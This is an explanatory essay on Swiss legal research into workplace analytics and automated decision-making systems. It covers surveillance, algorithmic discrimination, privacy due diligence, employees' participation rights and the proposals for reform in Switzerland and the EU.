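The survey included no small firms, and companies interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Gabriel Kasper, a member of the team, writes in an English summary of his thesis, *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, that 65 per cent of companies in Switzerland analyse their workforces, but a sample of large firms cannot establish this for all companies. Wildhaber and Ebert also report that only 53 per cent of employees understand what their employer analyses, but this is presumably an estimate by personnel managers, who were the survey's main recipients.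 The second round is now six years old and predates ChatGPT.

In case studies between 2018 and 2020, the team interviewed 20 to 25 employees and managers at five large Swiss corporate groups. Delivery staff said managers asked what they had been doing for eight minutes when the next house was 30 metres away. The software made no allowance for snow or ice, and some companies punished drivers for going slowly in low gear on frozen roads. Other companies discussed the same kind of numbers in regular appraisals.

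Employees thought their boss was obviously responsible for decisions based on the software, while bosses tended to blame the technology. Where staff disliked a system, they tricked it, so the company's data no longer measured what it was supposed to.

### Integrity, discrimination and privacy

The 2019 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, which Ulrich Leicht-Deobald wrote with Wildhaber, Weibel and four others, is about how such systems affect people's judgement. It distinguishes personal integrity, acting on one's own convictions, from compliance, doing what the rules require, and a workplace needs both. Wildhaber and her co-authors argue that software built for efficiency favours compliance over integrity, and that vendors who call their products objective play down the biases in them.

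For example, a driver who slows down on an icy road because he thinks it right gets a bad score. If his manager punishes him for it, he has a reason to drive faster next time, and the company has taught him to ignore his own judgement about safety. The article's remedies are teaching people to read data critically, making them more alert to ethical questions, involving users in system design, and creating private standards with the help of civil society groups. The paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to expect the shift towards compliance but doesn't measure it.

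In the same year, Wildhaber, Melinda Lohmann and Kasper published an article on discrimination by algorithms under Swiss law, which Wildhaber and Ebert later relied on heavily. Bias can come from the data, from the design of the model or from careless use of the results. It can be unintentional, and it can arise even when the software has no data on anyone's sex or origin, because quite trivial information can serve as a proxy for them. The best-known case is a recruitment tool that Amazon reportedly trained on data from its mostly male workforce. The tool filtered out women's CVs and never got past the test phase, according to AlgorithmWatch CH and syndicom's *Algorithmen am Arbeitsplatz* (2023).

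Switzerland has no general statute against discrimination at work. Separate laws cover sex, disability, genetic characteristics and the nationality of people with free-movement rights. Beyond these, employees can rely on Article 328 of the Code of Obligations, which obliges an employer to respect and protect their personality, a Swiss legal term that includes health, privacy and reputation. The article protects everybody and can cover a criminal record or smoking as well as age. But few people use it, because discrimination is hard to prove and the sanctions hardly deter anyone.

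Software that marks job applicants down for career gaps could indirectly discriminate against women if more women than men have such gaps because they stayed at home with children. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. To prove her case, a rejected applicant would need to know how the software scored everyone else, but she sees only a rejection email.

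The 2019 article concludes that even a revised anti-discrimination law could hardly deal with this. It finds more promise in data protection and, above all, in participation rights, which are employees' rights to be informed and consulted or to decide jointly. This is convincing for existing employees, whose representatives can ask about the software before the company uses it. It doesn't help the applicant much, because she has no representatives there and the company itself may not know how software it bought from a foreign supplier works.

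The weakness of data protection is that it relies on individuals. In the survey, about 60 per cent of employers said they obtained general consent through the employment contract. One employee in the case studies wondered how voluntary consent was if refusing meant a consultant would probably come and watch you all day. An employee who sues may win little and risks being dismissed on a pretext.

Wildhaber, Isabel Ebert and the Oxford labour lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl therefore proposed "Privacy Due Diligence" in a 2021 article in *Big Data & Society*. It is one of three papers from that year by Wildhaber and Ebert in the University of St. Gallen's *Publikationsverzeichnis SNF NFP 75*. Instead of leaving employees to defend themselves, the company has to look for harm to their privacy and deal with it, much as it might check its suppliers for child labour. The idea comes from the UN Guiding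 Principles on Business and Human Rights. In the 2023 opinion, Wildhaber and Ebert apply the four steps of those principles to software at work:

1. The company assesses the risks before it introduces a system, together with the employees' representatives, and repeats this every year or when it adds another tool.
2. It lists the safeguards it already has, looks for gaps and deals with the gravest risks first.
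3. It checks whether the safeguards work, and tells employees what it changed because of their comments.
4. It reports on the results and normally publishes the assessment, apart from technical and commercial secrets.

A company that follows these steps still assesses its own conduct. The Guiding Principles don't legally bind companies, and a firm that punishes drivers for braking on ice is unlikely to follow them voluntarily. Wildhaber and Ebert include a statutory duty to take such steps among their options for lawmakers.

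### The rules in the 2023 opinion

The union syndicom, which represents workers in communications and media, commissioned the opinion. AlgorithmWatch CH, a non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, set the questions. The questions concern automated decision-making (ADM) systems, which are software that makes, recommends or prepares decisions about people. These include systems where a manager makes the final decision, as is the case with most workplace systems.

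Article 328b of the Code of Obligations allows an employer to process data about its staff only if the data concern their suitability for the job or are necessary for carrying out the contract. Wildhaber and Ebert would exclude information unrelated to work even if it correlates with performance. But in 2021 the Federal Supreme Court held that an employer who breaches this article may still justify the breach under the Data Protection Act, for example by consent or an overriding interest. Legal scholars dispute this ruling, which gives employers more freedom to process staff data.

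The rule on surveillance is less strict than its wording suggests. Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Employment Act bans systems meant to monitor how employees behave at work. If an employer needs a system for another reason, such as safety or planning, it must set it up so that it doesn't harm employees' health or freedom of movement. In 2004 the Federal Supreme Court looked mainly at the purpose of the monitoring. In 2009 its criminal division considered the case of a jeweller who had filmed an employee taking cash from the till. It held that the ban covers only systems liable to harm employees' health or well-being, so occasional, brief monitoring may be legal even if watching staff is its main purpose. In *Monitoring systems in the workplace*, the federal data protection commissioner (FDPIC) still gives employers the simpler advice that they need an objective reason and cannot just monitor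 behaviour.

Employees' participation rights come mainly from the Participation Act of 1994. In businesses with at least 50 employees, the staff can demand elected representatives. In smaller ones, they exercise the rights themselves. The employer must inform them in good time of matters they need to know about. On health protection, it must also consult them. It can reject their proposals, but it must first hear and discuss them, and it must give reasons for a rejection.

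Much therefore depends on whether software counts as a health matter. Wildhaber and Ebert think every automated decision-making (ADM) system that could be used to monitor employees does, because surveillance affects health, but they admit that the law is unclear. *How employees can influence the use of algorithms in their workplace*, the English summary from the sponsor, AlgorithmWatch CH, suggests that perhaps all ADM systems qualify. Swiss law gives employees no veto over technical monitoring, whereas employers in Germany and Austria need the works council's agreement to introduce it.

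### A warehouse buys a shift planner

Suppose a wholesaler in Olten with 140 warehouse workers wants software to plan their shifts. The software forecasts orders and assigns people according to their availability, qualifications and how fast they have scanned parcels in recent months. A planner approves the roster every Thursday.

The company should talk to the elected representatives before it buys the software, ideally before a trial. It must explain briefly and clearly what the system does, but it needn't hand over the source code. It must also tell each worker what it will use their data for. Availability and qualifications are clearly necessary for planning shifts. Scanning speed is harder to justify, and the company should not use workers' social media posts at all.

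Because the software records how fast individuals work, it can monitor them. Wildhaber and Ebert argue that the company must therefore consult the employees' representatives. The representatives might say that people will skip breaks to keep their scores up, and propose that the software use each team's average speed instead. The company has to discuss this proposal and give its reasons if it refuses, but it may then go ahead.

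As an exception, employees have a right of joint decision on certain questions of working time, including some about shift changes and Sunday work. If the new roster departs from the normal rules in a way that requires their consent, the company cannot use it without that consent, whether a person or software drew it up. This right covers the hours and gives workers no veto over the software or the scanning data.

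Article 21 of the Data Protection Act lets people state their view and ask for a human review when a decision that seriously affects them is fully automated. It doesn't apply here because the planner approves every roster, even if she never changes one. The case studies suggest she rarely would. A parliamentary initiative that Wildhaber and Ebert cite would extend the protection to decisions based substantially on AI.

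If the company switches the software on without telling anyone, the workers can complain to the labour authorities, who usually impose no sanction. They can also go to court, but workers without an elected representation would all have to sue together, and lawyers disagree about whether an elected representation may sue. The union can ask a court to declare that the company ignored the workers' rights, but by then the software may have been planning shifts for a year.

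### Should unions and employers settle it themselves?

Wildhaber and Ebert agree with critics who call the Participation Act a "toothless tiger". Many companies don't know what rights it grants, it has no penalties, and employers may dismiss elected representatives for economic reasons. Parliament rejected attempts to strengthen participation rights in 2011 and 2016, and another attempt failed in 2020.

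Wildhaber and Ebert suggest a range of options for lawmakers. They could state expressly that software capable of monitoring staff requires consultation, and make elected employee representation compulsory in companies above a certain size. They could also let representatives call in experts and sue in their own name, protect them better against dismissal, and fine employers who ignore them. Another option is a right of joint decision on ADM systems. But Wildhaber and Ebert say that employers must be obliged to inform their workforce collectively as well as individually.

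But they think it worthwhile for unions and employers to seek their own solutions, preferably in collective agreements, before anyone revises the law. The parties know the industry, can act faster than parliament and can change the rules when the software changes. Swisscom, the largely state-owned telecoms company, has agreed rules on "smart data" with its unions, and its collective agreement makes those rules subject to employee participation.

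Hardly anyone else has done this. According to the opinion, most collective agreements repeat the statutory rules on health and safety and add nothing on digital surveillance. Swisscom is a large company with strong unions, but a warehouse without a collective agreement has nobody it could quickly negotiate one with, and its owner risks little by refusing. Bargaining would probably work better if employers knew that a law would follow if they failed to reach an agreement.

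The sponsors, AlgorithmWatch CH and syndicom, took a harder line in their own position paper the same month, turning several of the options into demands. They want consultation or joint decision on all uses with potentially great risks for employees, not only those that affect health, and outside experts at the employer's expense. They also want fines too large for a company to treat as a running cost. As an alternative, they suggest banning employers from using a system if they ignored the staff's right to a say on it. The paper cites Wildhaber's opinion throughout, but that alone does not make these demands hers. She and Ebert also reject one familiar union aim, a statutory right to seats on company boards, and say Switzerland has been right not to have it.

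Employers have a reasonable case against a stricter act. Parliament passed a framework law in the 1990s to leave room for negotiation, and the Federal Council used this argument in 2020 when it opposed a review of participation rights in digital workplaces. Ruth Derrer Balladore, then at the Swiss Employers' Association, had already criticised plans for a tougher act in 2009. A right of joint decision would also let employee representatives delay software that many of their colleagues might welcome, such as a planner that shares out unpopular shifts more fairly.

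Wildhaber and Ebert accept part of this, since they too would start with negotiation. They answer the rest by arguing that consultation is in the employer's interest, because employees who have had a say accept a system more readily and don't feed it useless data. The case studies support this, but they cover five companies, and those that consulted well may have been better managed anyway. The argument is also stronger for consultation than for a veto.

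### Her public views and the law since

Wildhaber made much the same points to a wider audience in a 2024 Swissinfo article, *Swiss employees less protected from AI risks than in the EU*. She said that Swiss companies usually don't consult employees when they introduce AI, although it often affects their health, for example through burnout or the feeling of being watched. "It is never a good idea not to involve employees," she added. Her emphasis on health is also legally useful, because an effect on health is what triggers the duty to consult. She thought people were right to fear for their jobs and advised them to learn to use AI.

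According to the article, her opinion is that lawmakers should require companies to inform and consult staff before using systems that may affect health. This summary is fair but incomplete, because it omits that she prefers to try negotiation first.

Its comparison with the EU is also out of date. In 2024 the EU had just passed its AI Act, which set strict duties for high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment and personnel management. In July 2026 it postponed those duties, and they now apply to these recruitment and personnel systems from 2 December 2027. Employees in the EU already have stronger protection against fully automated decisions, which the EU's data protection regulation forbids with some exceptions. Swiss law allows such decisions if the employer informs the person concerned and offers a review on request. Weibel told Swissinfo that companies were more likely to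 test new monitoring tools in the United States than in Switzerland, because much more is allowed there.

The draft law that the Swiss Federal Council ordered in February 2025 is to cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision in particular. It is due for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament receives a bill only after that consultation, so new rules would take effect well after 2026. Some of them could help employees find out how a system has assessed them. The Federal Council did not list participation rights, and it wanted non-binding measures, such as industry agreements, alongside the law.
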